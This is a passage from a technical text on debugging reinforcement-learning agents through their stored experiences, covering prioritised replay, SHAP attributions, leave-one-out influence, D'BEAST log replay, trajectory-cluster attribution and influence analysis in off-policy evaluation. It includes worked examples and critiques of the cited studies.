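In the balancing-robot example, once the value has settled at 66.9, each wrongly flagged record has an error of −65.9 and every other record has an error of about 0.3. The faulty records would therefore all be at the top of the list.

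A rare and valuable event would be there too. If an agent expects nothing from opening a door and finds a treasure worth 100, the error is about 100. A sensor fault that records a reward of 100 gives the same error. Prioritised replay treats them alike. In the form that Liu and Zou analyse, the probability of drawing record i is

P(i) = |δᵢ|^β / Σⱼ |δⱼ|^β

where δ is the TD error and β sets how strongly the draws favour large errors. Suppose one record in a thousand has an error of 100 and the rest have an error of 1. Uniform sampling picks the unusual record in 0.1 per cent of draws. With β = 1 this rises to 9.1 per cent, and with β = 2 to 90.9 per cent. These extra draws help the agent learn about a real treasure quickly, but they also spread the effect of a sensor fault.

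To tell the two apart, the engineer has to look at the record and check whether the next state shows the treasure. In a simulator, the engineer can often restore the earlier state and repeat the action. Other records of the same action in the same state also help, though different rewards don't prove a fault. For example, if an action ends the episode with a reward of either 0 or 100, with equal probability, its learned value settles near 50 and every record keeps an error of about 50.

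A record with a small error can still be faulty. The faulty zero rewards in log A had no error at all. Training can also shrink the error on a faulty record by fitting it. The error on the −100 record from the grid was −100 on its first draw but only about −17 after eight draws, so the check is worth repeating with an early checkpoint.

### Tools for browsing an agent's experiences

Some faults only show up as a pattern over many steps. The design of *DRLViz* (2019), a tool for studying agents with memory, included watching how experts looked for such patterns. They printed a network's internal values, sometimes only for moments when a certain object was in view, and searched for unusual ones by hand.

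*DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first visual tools for this work. It displays an episode of the Atari game Breakout as a coloured strip of actions and rewards, with random actions marked. The user can search the actions as text, where 0 means staying still, 2 means moving right and 3 means moving left. The pattern (20\*30\*){5,} finds places where the paddle went right and then left at least five times in a row, with or without pauses. The user can play the video of each match.

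Using DQNViz, Wang and colleagues found that some random actions helped the agent escape a repeating loop, while others interrupted a good move and lost a life. They then wrote a rule that used pattern detection to decide when the agent should act at random. Over 25,000 game steps, averaged over ten runs, the agent scored 4,899 points with 503 random actions under this rule, compared with 4,199 points and 1,269 random actions when it acted at random 5 per cent of the time. Reducing the random rate to 2 per cent gave about as few random actions as the rule but only 3,781 points, so the timing of the actions mattered as well as their number. These results come from one game, and Saldanha (2019), in *ReLVis*, criticised DQNViz for being limited to a single environment with a few discrete actions.

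Later tools cover more kinds of agent, but few are recent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists five visual toolkits, none newer than 2021. One of them, PolicyExplainer, offers eight ways to examine a policy but needs states whose features people can interpret. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a newer system, VISITOR, as a general framework for exploring sequences of states. The paper's own tool instead lets people compare groups of agent behaviours so that their preferences can guide further training.

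## Computing feature attributions on replay-buffer samples

Replaying a stored episode shows an engineer what the agent did, but not which parts of the screen its network responded to. Sullivan and Longo (2023), in *Explaining Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHapley Additive exPlanations*, proposed using SHAP to identify those parts. They took states from an Atari agent's replay buffer and made heat maps of the pixels that raised or lowered the value of each action, hoping this would help people debug the agent.

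### Shapley values

SHAP treats a network's input features as players in a cooperative game and the network's output as the payout they share. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(C) is the output when only the features in the set C are known, and the sum covers every set C that leaves out feature i. The fractions weight the terms so that φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i is revealed, if the features are revealed one at a time in random order.

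A network can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from a background set of ordinary inputs. The network's average output over this set is the base value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the base value, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the network changes to rely on it more.

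Suppose a tiny network estimates the value of braking from a car's speed and its gap to the car ahead:

Q(brake) = 2 × max(0, speed − gap)

The stored state has a speed of 5 and a gap of 1. The background set contains one state, with a speed of 2 and a gap of 3.

| Known features | Input to the network | Q(brake) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Speed 2, gap 3 | 0 |
| Speed | Speed 5, gap 3 | 4 |
| Gap | Speed 2, gap 1 | 2 |
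| Both | Speed 5, gap 1 | 8 |

Speed therefore scores ½ [(4 − 0) + (8 − 2)] = 5, and the gap scores ½ [(2 − 0) + (8 − 4)] = 3. The two scores add up to the whole rise from 0 to 8.

Two features form four possible sets, so the network has to run only four times, once for each set. A screen of 80 by 80 pixels has 6,400 features, and the number of possible sets has 1,927 digits, so any method for images has to approximate.

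### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on an earlier method called DeepLIFT, is a fast way to approximate SHAP values for neural networks. It runs the network on the stored state and on a background state, then works backwards from the output. For each part of the network, it computes a multiplier, the change in that part's output divided by the change in its input.

1. Between the background state and the stored state, speed − gap rises from −1 to 4, a change of 5. The output of the max function rises from 0 to 4, a change of 4, so its multiplier is 4/5 = 0.8. The final doubling has a multiplier of 2.
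2. Speed rose by 3, so it contributes 3 × 0.8 × 2 = 4.8.
3. The gap shrank by 2, which raises speed − gap by 2, so it contributes 2 × 0.8 × 2 = 3.2.

These scores also add up to 8, but the exact values were 5 and 3. The error arises because Deep SHAP treats the max function as a straight line between the two states. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) notes that the method is exact when the whole network is linear. DeepLIFT's estimates are biased for other networks, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022).

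With several background states, Deep SHAP repeats the calculation for each one and averages the results. Suppose the engineer adds a second background state with a speed of 5 and a gap of 3. The stored state has the same speed, so speed scores 0 against this background, while the gap scores 4. The averages are now 2.4 for speed and 3.6 for the gap. The gap now scores higher than speed, although the network and the stored state have not changed. An engineer who saves a heat map should therefore save the background set with it.

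A game-playing network has one output for each action, so Deep SHAP produces a heat map for each one. Red pixels raise the action's value and blue pixels lower it. MsPacman has nine actions, so each stored screen has nine maps. Each map shows only how the action's value differs from the same action's average on the background screens, so a lot of red doesn't mean that the agent will choose that action.

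Filling in pixels from other screens is also a problem because it may produce a screen that can't occur, such as a maze with two players in it. Beechey and colleagues warn that the network's response to such a state has no clear meaning.

### Twenty Atari games with smaller and smaller buffers

Sullivan and Longo wanted to know how small a replay buffer could be before the agent's scores fell. They trained agents on 20 Atari games for 200 episodes each, which they estimated at 400,000 steps per game. Each time they sampled the buffer, they drew 154 samples, trained the agent on 128 and set aside the other 26 for Deep SHAP.

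They used eight buffer capacities: 1,000,000, 500,000, 100,000, 50,000, 10,000, 5,000, 1,000 and 500. The paper's description of the method lists 100 instead of 1,000, but its results and their earlier workshop paper, *Optimizing Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHAP Explanations* (2023), use 1,000.

They compared the rewards from all 20 games with Dunn's test, which ranks the results and checks each pair of capacities for a difference.

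| Capacities compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| 10,000 and 5,000 | 0.993 |
| 1,000,000 and 10,000 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 and 5,000 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 and 500,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.480 |

Sullivan and Longo concluded from the first row that engineers can cut the capacity from 10,000 to 5,000 without significantly affecting reward. This doesn't establish that the two capacities work equally well. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if capacity had no effect. It can be high because capacity has little effect, but also because there is too little data or because opposite effects cancel out. If the smaller buffer helped in ten games and did equal harm in the other ten, the pooled ranks could be almost the same.

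In the workshop paper, the smallest acceptable buffer capacity varied from 500 in Asterix to 1,000,000 in Freeway and Seaquest. To support a claim of equal performance, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept in each game, say 5 per cent, and then show that the likely range of the true difference lies within that margin.

There are other reasons to doubt the comparison. A run of 400,000 steps can't fill a buffer of 500,000, so the two largest buffers never discarded anything and should have performed alike, yet the test found a clear difference between them. Something other than capacity must have caused it, perhaps chance differences between training runs. Successive episodes of one run also come from nearly the same agent, so counting them as independent results makes p-values too small.

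At least one entry in the full table also looks wrong. The table gives 0.722 for 500,000 against 10,000 but less than 0.001 for 500,000 against 5,000. With groups of equal size, these values can't both be right if 10,000 and 5,000 have almost identical ranks.

The agents were also weak, so they are a poor test of how much stored experience a good agent needs. Sullivan and Longo write that their network was too simple to score highly, and it got no usable results in Montezuma's Revenge or Venture.

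### Reading the MsPacman maps

For MsPacman, buffer capacities of 1,000,000, 100,000 and 1,000 gave the best scores. Sullivan and Longo used Deep SHAP to investigate why a buffer with a capacity of only 1,000 had done so well, and described two moments from that run.

Episode 167 came just before a large reward. The value of moving up and left had been low but was rising. Sullivan and Longo took this to mean that the agent was considering going further left because both ghosts were moving away and leaving it room. The map for this action had a faint blue tint around the player, which they attributed to the pull of the pellets on the right.

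By episode 177 the reward had risen sharply. The values of all actions had fallen except moving right, standing still, and moving up-left. The map for up-left had a bright red semicircle in the middle, which Sullivan and Longo interpreted as the replay of past deaths. They conjectured that dark blue areas marked places where ghosts had been but the agent no longer expected them. The reward then dropped suddenly, and they suggested that a larger buffer or a better way of choosing samples might have prevented this.

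These accounts go well beyond what the maps show. Red pixels in the up-left map show only that this part of the screen raised the value of that action compared with the background screens, not that the network learned this from deaths. A buffer of 1,000 entries would hold between half an episode and five episodes, depending on whether an entry is one step or ten, so any deaths in it must have been recent. An engineer could search the buffer for deaths, count them and check where they happened.

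The claims about movement are also in doubt because both papers describe the network's input as a single 80 by 80 image, even though they group ten successive images together. If that description is right, the network could not detect which way a ghost was moving, because a still image doesn't show it.

Sullivan and Longo offer the images "only as a visual illustration", not as support for their hypothesis about capacity. They did not plant a known fault for the maps to reveal, so the experiment can't show how often an engineer using them would find a real fault. The workshop paper presents heat maps as an aid to choosing the buffer size, but it gives no rule for choosing a size from a map.

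### What the map ignores in the stored record

Deep SHAP uses only the state from each stored experience. If a fault changed the stored reward from 10 to −100, an attribution map made before any further training would stay the same. The map would also be the same if the same screen came from a new game instead of the buffer.

The map therefore explains only why the network gives this output, which is the first of the four questions about a decision, and it can't be used to distinguish log A from log B.

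Attributing the TD error instead of the action value adds very little, even though the TD error includes the reward. The target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) doesn't depend on the pixels of s, so each pixel keeps its old score with the sign reversed. If the engineer treats the reward as one more feature, its score is exactly r minus the average reward in the background set, which the engineer can calculate without any attribution.

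Comparing attribution maps from two checkpoints is more informative, provided that the engineer uses the same stored screen and background set for both. The differences then come only from changes in the network. But they combine the effects of every update between the checkpoints, so they don't isolate the effect of one sample. Measuring that effect requires a different experiment, such as leave-one-out influence, in which the engineer removes the sample and trains again.

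### Tests of SHAP on reinforcement-learning agents

SHAP scores need checking even when they are used only to explain the current network. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested them in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* on six simulated control tasks with 8 to 27 state features. They used KernelSHAP, which runs the network on many partly filled-in inputs and fits a linear model to the results. Their findings may not apply to Deep SHAP or to images.

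They computed scores with background sets of between 1 and 100 states and compared them with scores from a set of 1,000. Five states were enough to bring the error below the normal spread of the scores. When they chose the states at random, the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states, so four times as many states halved it. Grouping similar states and using the centre of each group gave smaller errors than random choice.

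They also tested whether the agent needed the high-scoring features. They replaced one feature at a time with its average value and recorded the agent's return. If the scores reflect how much the agent needs each feature, replacing a higher-scoring feature should give a lower return, so the correlation between score and return should be near −1.

| Task | Correlation between SHAP importance and remaining return |
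|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | −0.69 |
| Ant | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.53 |
| Hopper | −0.04 |

In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to keep its balance, hiding any feature ruined the agent's performance. A low attribution score therefore doesn't mean that a feature is safe to ignore, especially in a task where one bad action can end the episode. However, the agent depended on features that the task mostly did not require. When Engelhardt and colleagues trained new Hopper agents that each lacked one feature, most reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent that had all of them.

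A third warning is that a sudden jump in a feature's score over time does not necessarily mean the feature has just become important. In Swimmer, the scores jumped because the action did. The scores must add up to the difference between the action and its average, so when the action changes sharply, at least some of them must change too.

Using samples from a replay buffer adds another source of error, because the current agent may no longer visit the stored states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this error in a 53-state version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where they could compute the exact answer. They trained a separate network to estimate the quantities in the Shapley formula, and it was less accurate when trained on the agent's old buffer than on new data from the final policy. Giving more weight to records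 whose actions the final policy was more likely to choose reduced the error but did not remove it.

In another experiment, the explanation network was trained alongside the agent. When the network got only one or two updates per agent update, its error rose sharply while the agent's policy was changing fast, but with 10 or 50 updates the error stayed fairly low. An engineer who saves an explanation network during a run should therefore check that it still matches the current policy.

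A serious fault can also leave almost no trace in the scores. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) computed SHAP scores for three trained MsPacman agents, using new games rather than a replay buffer. One agent took the same action at every step, whatever was on the screen, so its scores were close to zero for every feature. Someone looking for unusual bright spots would find none, but counting the agent's actions would reveal the problem immediately.

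### Searching many maps for anomalies

People can easily make up a story to explain a single heat map, as the MsPacman readings show. A more systematic approach would be to make maps for thousands of stored states and look for outliers.

1. Choose one checkpoint and one background set, and keep both fixed.
2. Draw a few thousand states from the buffer and compute the map for the action the agent took in each.
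3. Reduce each map to a few numbers, such as the share of the total score that falls on the player, the ghosts, the walls and the score display. Comparing raw pixels would mostly group screens by where the player was standing.
4. Group similar maps with a clustering method, and list those that are far from every group.
5. Open the full record for each outlier and for a few typical members of each group, including the reward and the next state.

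These attributions could expose an irrelevant cue, such as a points display that receives most of the score in a group of states, or a disconnected sensor, whose feature would score zero in every state. They could also expose damaged inputs. In the braking example, suppose a faulty sensor records a gap of 0 when the speed is 2. With the first background state, the gap scores 4 and speed scores 0, which would look odd if most records split the score between them.

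An outlier needs further checking because it may be valid data. A car that is actually touching the one ahead would produce the same scores as the faulty sensor, and a rare bonus item in a game might look just as unusual. Simpler checks would also find many of these faults first. A range check on the gap would catch the bad reading if zero is impossible, and a black screen is easy to find without SHAP.

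The search would miss other faults. If the points display influences the agent in every state, those maps form the largest group and none of them is an outlier, which is why step 5 includes typical members. Wrong rewards and end-of-episode flags affect the maps only through what the network has already learned from them. A map of stored states also can't show that the agent never tried an action.

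The evidence for such a search is indirect. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes a similar approach for an industrial compressed-air controller. It averages SHAP scores over many inputs to find the most important features, then plots each feature's score against its value to check whether the relationship is physically plausible. For unusual decisions, it breaks the output down into each feature's contribution, and it recommends this for debugging. These are sensible ways to look for faults, but they don't establish how many faults a search would find or how many false alarms it would raise. Sullivan and Longo's maps don't establish this either, because nobody knew what fault they should show.

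### Sorting the buffer by the reason for each reward

Explanations can also organise a replay buffer without heat maps. In *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments*, Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok (2021) trained driving agents in environments with many traffic rules and exceptions. A separate program containing the rules labelled each batch of experience with the reason for its reward, such as a penalty for driving at 75 where the limit was 50. The software then stored batches with the same label together in a cluster.

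Two kinds of label were tried. A "why" label gives the rule behind the reward, and if several rules apply, the batch goes into the smallest of the matching clusters. A "how" label records only whether the agent did better or worse than its recent average, so it requires no knowledge of the rules. Combining the two splits each rule's cluster into a better group and a worse one.

Training first selects a cluster, then draws a batch from it, favouring batches with large TD errors. This is meant to keep rare exceptions in training even when thousands of ordinary steps outnumber them. Sovrano and colleagues tested versions of DQN and two other off-policy methods on nine navigation tasks, and report consistently better performance than with standard prioritised replay.

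The labels were designed to improve training, but they would be useful for debugging too. Counting the records in each cluster would show which rules the agent had hardly encountered. A record labelled as speeding but with a positive reward would point to a fault in the reward or in the labelling program. A heat map can't reveal that contradiction, because it doesn't use the reward. But somebody has to write a program that identifies the reason for each reward, which is practical for traffic rules but much harder when the reward comes from a learned model or human ratings.

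## Removing stored experiences and replaying the training

Deleting a stored experience and repeating the training measures the effect of the whole record, including its reward. The difficulty is the cost.

### Leave-one-out influence

Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, define the influence of an experience eᵢ in a replay buffer B as

influence(eᵢ) = L(agent trained on B without eᵢ) − L(agent trained on all of B)

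Here L is the attribution target, the quantity the engineer wants to explain. It could be the agent's return, the error in its action values, or the probability of one action. If L is the return, a negative influence means the experience helped, because the agent gets a lower return without it.

In the grid example, the value of going up from s2 was 0.36 until the −100 record lowered it to −19.65, a drop of 20.01. The next try succeeded and moved the value a fifth of the way to its target. After that update, the value was −15.07 with the record and would have been 0.94 without it, so the record's influence had shrunk to 16.01. More updates with the same targets would shrink it further.

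Measuring this for every experience takes one retraining per experience. Agents with replay buffers typically add one experience per training iteration, so after I iterations the buffer holds about I experiences. Leaving out each in turn takes about I retrainings of I iterations each, or I² iterations in total. Hiraoka and colleagues put I between a thousand and a million for typical runs, so the total can reach a trillion iterations.

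They estimated that leave-one-out would take about 462 days for a run of 1.5 million iterations on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. That looks far too low, because the run took about 39 hours even with their faster method, which uses masked networks instead of retraining. About 290 such runs would fit in 462 days, or one for every 5,000 experiences. Running it once for every experience would take thousands of years. Hu and colleagues rule out retraining for agents that collect their own data because it requires too much computation.

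Even with unlimited computing time, the results could be misleading. Two neural networks trained on the same buffer with different random seeds usually differ, and removing one experience among a million may have less effect than changing the seed. Leave-one-out also misses faults that many records share. If a thousand records have the same wrong reward, deleting one changes almost nothing, because the other 999 remain. Deleting them together would reveal the fault, but a buffer of n records has 2ⁿ possible groups, so the engineer needs some idea of which records belong together.

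### Replaying a driving agent's log

Replay is exact and takes little computation when the agent keeps its action values in a table, because each update is one line of arithmetic. Irfan and colleagues use this kind of replay in D'BEAST, their method for tracing an agent's decisions to its bad experiences.

The agent drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. Every 0.2 seconds it chooses one of nine combinations of steering (left, straight or right) and pedals (throttle, coast or brake), based on seven coarse features such as its speed and the gap to the nearest object. It earns a reward for each metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 0.1 per decision. Leaving the road carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. Minor hazards, such as touching the edge of the lane, carry a penalty of 1. The full task is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian.

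A "bad" experience is any update with a safety or task event of this kind, whatever its total reward. Training had six stages, and each continued from the table that the previous stage had produced. For each stage, Irfan and colleagues replayed the log from the same starting table in three ways:

- FULL applies every update and reproduces the trained table exactly.
- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
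- NEUTRALIZE keeps the bad experiences, including any end of episode, but removes their penalties.

They then let the three agents drive from 40 starting positions that they had not used in training.

| Stage | Bad experiences, % of updates | Goals, FULL | Goals, SKIP | Goals, NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20 | 40 | 27 | 9 |
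| Parked vehicle | 32 | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14 | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task (last 1,200 episodes) | 22 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, the trained agent reached the goal from 33 starts, and the other two agents never did. In three of the earlier stages, the edits made almost no difference. Where they mattered, removing only the penalties did at least as much damage as removing the whole experiences. A record of driving off the road still contains a reward for the metres covered on the way, so without the penalty, it can make that action look attractive. In all 40 of its failures on the full task, NEUTRALIZE drove off the road.

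The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look. SKIP dropped 75,614 updates on the full task, and Irfan and colleagues did not try dropping the same number of ordinary updates. Many of the agent's choices were near ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between its two best actions. With gaps that small, dropping any fifth of the log might have ruined the agent's performance.

They also ran the method on six small textbook tasks, including FrozenLake, which served as a control. In FrozenLake the agent crosses ice with holes in it, and falling into a hole ends the episode with a reward of 0. Because there is no penalty to remove, NEUTRALIZE produced the same agent as FULL. SKIP changed the agent's choice in one state and cut its success rate from 11.0 to 7.5 per cent. In Taxi, SKIP made the agent prefer an illegal pickup in one state, but that state was off its route, so its driving did not change.

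### Which experience changed one decision

Irfan and colleagues then looked for the experiences behind individual decisions. They found 143 cases in which FULL reached the goal and SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed from the same start. In 140 of these cases, FULL would have made at least one of the failing agent's last ten decisions differently, and the researchers picked the latest such decision. After merging repeats, they had 47 decisions to explain.

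For each one, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that FULL's choice depended on. They removed the whole group if SKIP had failed, or only its penalties if NEUTRALIZE had failed. To keep the search short, they considered only bad experiences in the same state or in the states that the two competing actions led to.

They found a group for all 47 decisions, and in 46 cases FULL switched to the failing agent's action. The median group size was one experience. In 29 of the 46 cases, the group consisted of earlier attempts at that action in the same state that had ended badly. In another 15, the group came from the state that the action led to and affected the decision only through bootstrapping. An engineer who searched the log only for the state where the decision was made would have missed it.

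The junction decision described earlier, where the agent brakes and steers left instead of driving straight on, is their running example. In training episode 435, the agent had driven straight on with the throttle in this state and left the road. This experience, which they call E, lowered the value of driving straight on from 41.65 to 32.53. The agent's preference is the value of braking and steering left minus the value of driving straight on:

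| Log | Preference for braking and steering left | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 | Brake and steer left |
| E without its penalty | 0.48 | Brake and steer left |
| Without E | −1.49 | Drive straight on |

E therefore adds 7.63 to the preference, of which 5.66 comes from the penalty and 1.97 from the rest of the record. The rest contributes because the episode ended there, so even without the penalty the learning target is far below the value the agent had expected.

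As a check, Irfan and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere in the log, which never changed a decision. This is close to guaranteed in a table, since most records concern other states. In a harder check, they removed ordinary, unpenalised experiences of the failing action in the same state. This changed 6 of the 26 decisions that had such records, so ordinary experiences sometimes mattered too.

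Another test checked whether the explained decisions affected the drive. The failing agent drove up to the decision, and then FULL took over. In nine valid cases, FULL reached the goal three times. When it took over without the explaining experiences, it failed all nine times, in the same way as the failing agent. In the six cases where FULL failed, the decision came too late, only one to four steps before the car left the road. The method picks the last decision on which the two agents differ, so an engineer looking for where the problem began would often have to look further back.

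FULL passed through the explained state in only 38 of the 140 cases, so most of the explanations concern states that the trained agent rarely reaches. Four of the 47 decisions were exact ties, which the software broke by the order of the actions. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so another training run might give different explanations.

### What a fixed log cannot show

Replay leaves the rest of the log as it was, but an agent that had not learned from E would have driven differently from episode 435 onwards. It might well have gone straight on at the junction again, left the road and recorded a new penalty to replace the missing one. SKIP also deletes the later road departures in the stage, so the agent cannot learn from those either. Replay can therefore exaggerate how much an experience matters. The 0 out of 40 is the result of training on this log without its bad experiences,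 and it does not show how an agent would drive if it missed those experiences but went on training.

Replay can also make a decisive experience look irrelevant. Suppose again that going left gives 0.5 and going right gives 1, that both values start at 0, and that the step size is 1. The agent always follows its values and goes right when they are equal. On its first try, a sensor glitch records −1 for going right, so the agent goes left from then on. Deleting the glitch and replaying the log gives Q(right) = 0 and Q(left) = 0.5. The agent still goes left, so the glitch appears to have no influence on the return. But an agent that had never learned from the glitch would have gone right again, received 1 and kept going right, so the glitch halved the return.

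More replay does not solve this problem. Rege (2026) proved in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that, in general, replay cannot determine the full effect of an experience, even if one replays every log the agent might have collected. Rege also gives an example, a simple task of repeated choices between two options, in which replay gets the sign of an experience's effect wrong, so a helpful experience would look harmful or the reverse.

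In some simple tasks, however, the agent affects its future data only through the probabilities of its actions. If the log contains those probabilities, the engineer can reweight the logged data to estimate what a changed agent would have collected. This works only if the original agent sometimes took the actions the changed agent would take.

Otherwise the engineer has to let the agent collect new data. With a simulator and a checkpoint from just before episode 435, the engineer can resume training several times with the record and several times without it, skipping the one update in the runs without it. Each version needs several runs because chance also affects what the agent collects. Early work, such as *RL-IF* (2026), aims to estimate this sampling effect with fewer runs.

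### Removing groups of trajectories from an offline dataset

An offline agent learns from a fixed log and collects no data of its own, so replaying the log leaves nothing out. Retraining still takes compute, and *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) reduced the amount by removing whole groups of trajectories at a time. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from an episode or part of one. The usual reason for working with trajectories, given in *TREX* (2026), is that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences and not from independent data points.

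The method has four main steps:

1. A sequence model turns each state, action and reward in a trajectory into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the trajectory.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar trajectories and chooses the number of groups itself.
3. The engineer trains one new agent without each cluster, using the same algorithm, settings and starting weights as for the original agent.
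4. For a given state, the software finds the clusters whose removal changes the agent's action most. If several tie, it picks the one whose removal changes a numerical summary of the whole dataset least.

Deshmukh and colleagues tried this on a grid world, on the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For HalfCheetah, they cut 1,000 trajectories into 25-step pieces and grouped them into ten clusters, so they had to retrain only ten times. Many clusters had a recognisable theme. In Seaquest, one contained scenes of the submarine refilling its oxygen, and another showed it bursting.

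In the grid world, the method traced a move to the right partly to trajectories that never passed near the cell where the agent made the move. This is plausible because bootstrapping carries values from distant states. A simple search of the log would not have found those trajectories. Removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2 to 14 per cent of states, so the changes were fairly specific.

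In Seaquest, whichever of the eight clusters was missing, the new agent chose a different action from the original between 90 and 94 per cent of the time. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two agents acting at random would differ about 94 per cent of the time. A changed action is therefore very weak evidence that the missing cluster caused the change. Deshmukh and colleagues could have measured how often actions differ without removing any data by training several agents on the complete data with different seeds, but they report no such comparison.

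According to the paper's text, the original agent's estimated return is at least as high as that of every retrained agent, but the tables show exceptions. In Seaquest, removing one cluster raised the estimate from 86.0 to 87.3, and removing another raised it to 89.2. In HalfCheetah, removing any one of three clusters raised the estimate, with the largest rise from 131.5 to 138.8. These clusters may contain harmful data that an engineer should inspect, or the differences may be due to chance.

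Removing another Seaquest cluster cut the estimate to 3.0, although the method attributed only 3 per cent of decisions to it. A cluster can be essential to the agent's performance even if it rarely appears in the explanations.

Deshmukh and colleagues also repeated the Seaquest test with a second learning algorithm and concluded that the clusters played similar roles. However, the shares of changed actions in the two tables are identical to four decimal places for all eight clusters. Two different algorithms would be unlikely to produce identical results, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

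Two groups tried to reproduce the work in 2024. The released code covered only the grid world, so both groups had to rebuild the other experiments. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) found partial support for the claims that agents trained without a cluster have a lower estimated return, that clusters contain similar behaviour, and that distant trajectories influence decisions. It covered the grid world, Seaquest, HalfCheetah and Breakout, and added Q\*Bert, an Atari game not in the original paper.

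This reproduction could not confirm the result of the original user study, in which ten people who knew the grid world chose the method's trajectory as the best explanation 70 per cent of the time. In *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, however, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) tested the method in the grid world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah and judged it effective, but their larger user study suggested that people find its explanations harder to interpret in complex environments.

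Part of the difficulty may be that a long trajectory can contain several behaviours. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits offline trajectories into segments that each show one behaviour, and traces actions to those segments.

### Finding the records behind a value estimate

A hospital can't try out a new treatment policy on patients just to see how well it does. Researchers instead estimate its return from records of what doctors did, which is called off-policy evaluation. A few faulty records can distort that estimate, and Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find them. The policy stays fixed, so the attribution target is the estimate of its value, not anything the agent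 does. If v̂ is the estimate from all the data and v̂₋ⱼ the estimate without record j, the influence of the record is

Iⱼ = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂

They divide its size by that of v̂ and flag any record that changes the estimate by more than 5 per cent.

They can compute this exactly without repeating the evaluation for every record. In their main version, the value of an action in a state is the average over N similar records, each of which contributes a target y, its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Removing record j changes the average q̂ by

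(q̂ − yⱼ) / (N − 1)

If four similar records have a target of −0.2 and a fifth has −0.7, the average is −0.3. Removing the fifth raises the average by 0.4/4 = 0.1. With 49 ordinary records instead of four, removing the unusual one raises the average by only 0.01. An unusual record therefore matters most where data is sparse. A second term in the formula propagates the change back to the states that lead there.

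If the software flags nothing, the estimate is at least stable. If it flags a record, an expert decides whether the record is typical. If the log contains no similar case of the action the policy would take after a flagged record, the data can't support an evaluation. When a chain of records leads to a large reward, the software shows the expert only one of them to save time, since removing any one has the same effect as removing the whole chain.

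Gottesman and colleagues first tested this on a simulator of tumour growth, where they knew the right answer. With plenty of data, the estimate was within 1 per cent of the truth and the software flagged nothing. With less data, the estimate was wrong by 38 per cent and the software flagged a dead end. In a third case, a few unusual patients made the estimate wrong by 23 per cent, and the software flagged the records that departed sharply from the expected course.

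They then used 6,863 records from 346 intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The software flagged only six records, which an intensive-care doctor could examine one by one. One of them changed the estimate by 29 per cent. In that record, the patient's blood pressure apparently plunged, but nobody gave any treatment, and the patient was alert and otherwise stable. The doctor judged the reading to be either a measurement error or a brief, unimportant drop. In another record, a patient got worse but received treatment only at the next time step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp.

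The researchers replaced the first patient's reading with that patient's last normal one and moved the second patient's treatment one step earlier. The software then no longer flagged either record, but this doesn't prove the corrections were right, because any edit that makes a record look ordinary will tend to remove the flag. The evidence for the corrections is the doctor's judgement, which drew on the patient's other measurements before and after the flagged moment.

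The method can also miss faulty records, because a record has little influence if it leads to no reward or if many others share its fault. Which records are flagged also depends on how the researchers calculate the estimate. On the same simulated cancer data, three versions of importance sampling, another estimation method, each identified different patients as the most influential.

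## Estimating influence in a replay buffer without retraining

A single training run can provide both sides of a leave-one-out comparison if part of the network never trains on the experience being tested. Hiraoka and colleagues used this idea in Policy Iteration with Turn-over Dropout (PIToD), a method for agents with replay buffers. Each experience trains only a random half of the network, and the other half later stands in for an agent that never had the experience.

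### Turn-over dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each update, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (Kobayashi, Yokoi et al., 2020) instead gives each training sample a fixed random mask, which switches off about half the units whenever the network trains on that sample. Flipping the mask after training leaves only the units that the sample never updated switched on. The difference between the network's errors on a test case with the original mask and with the flipped one estimates the sample's influence on that case.

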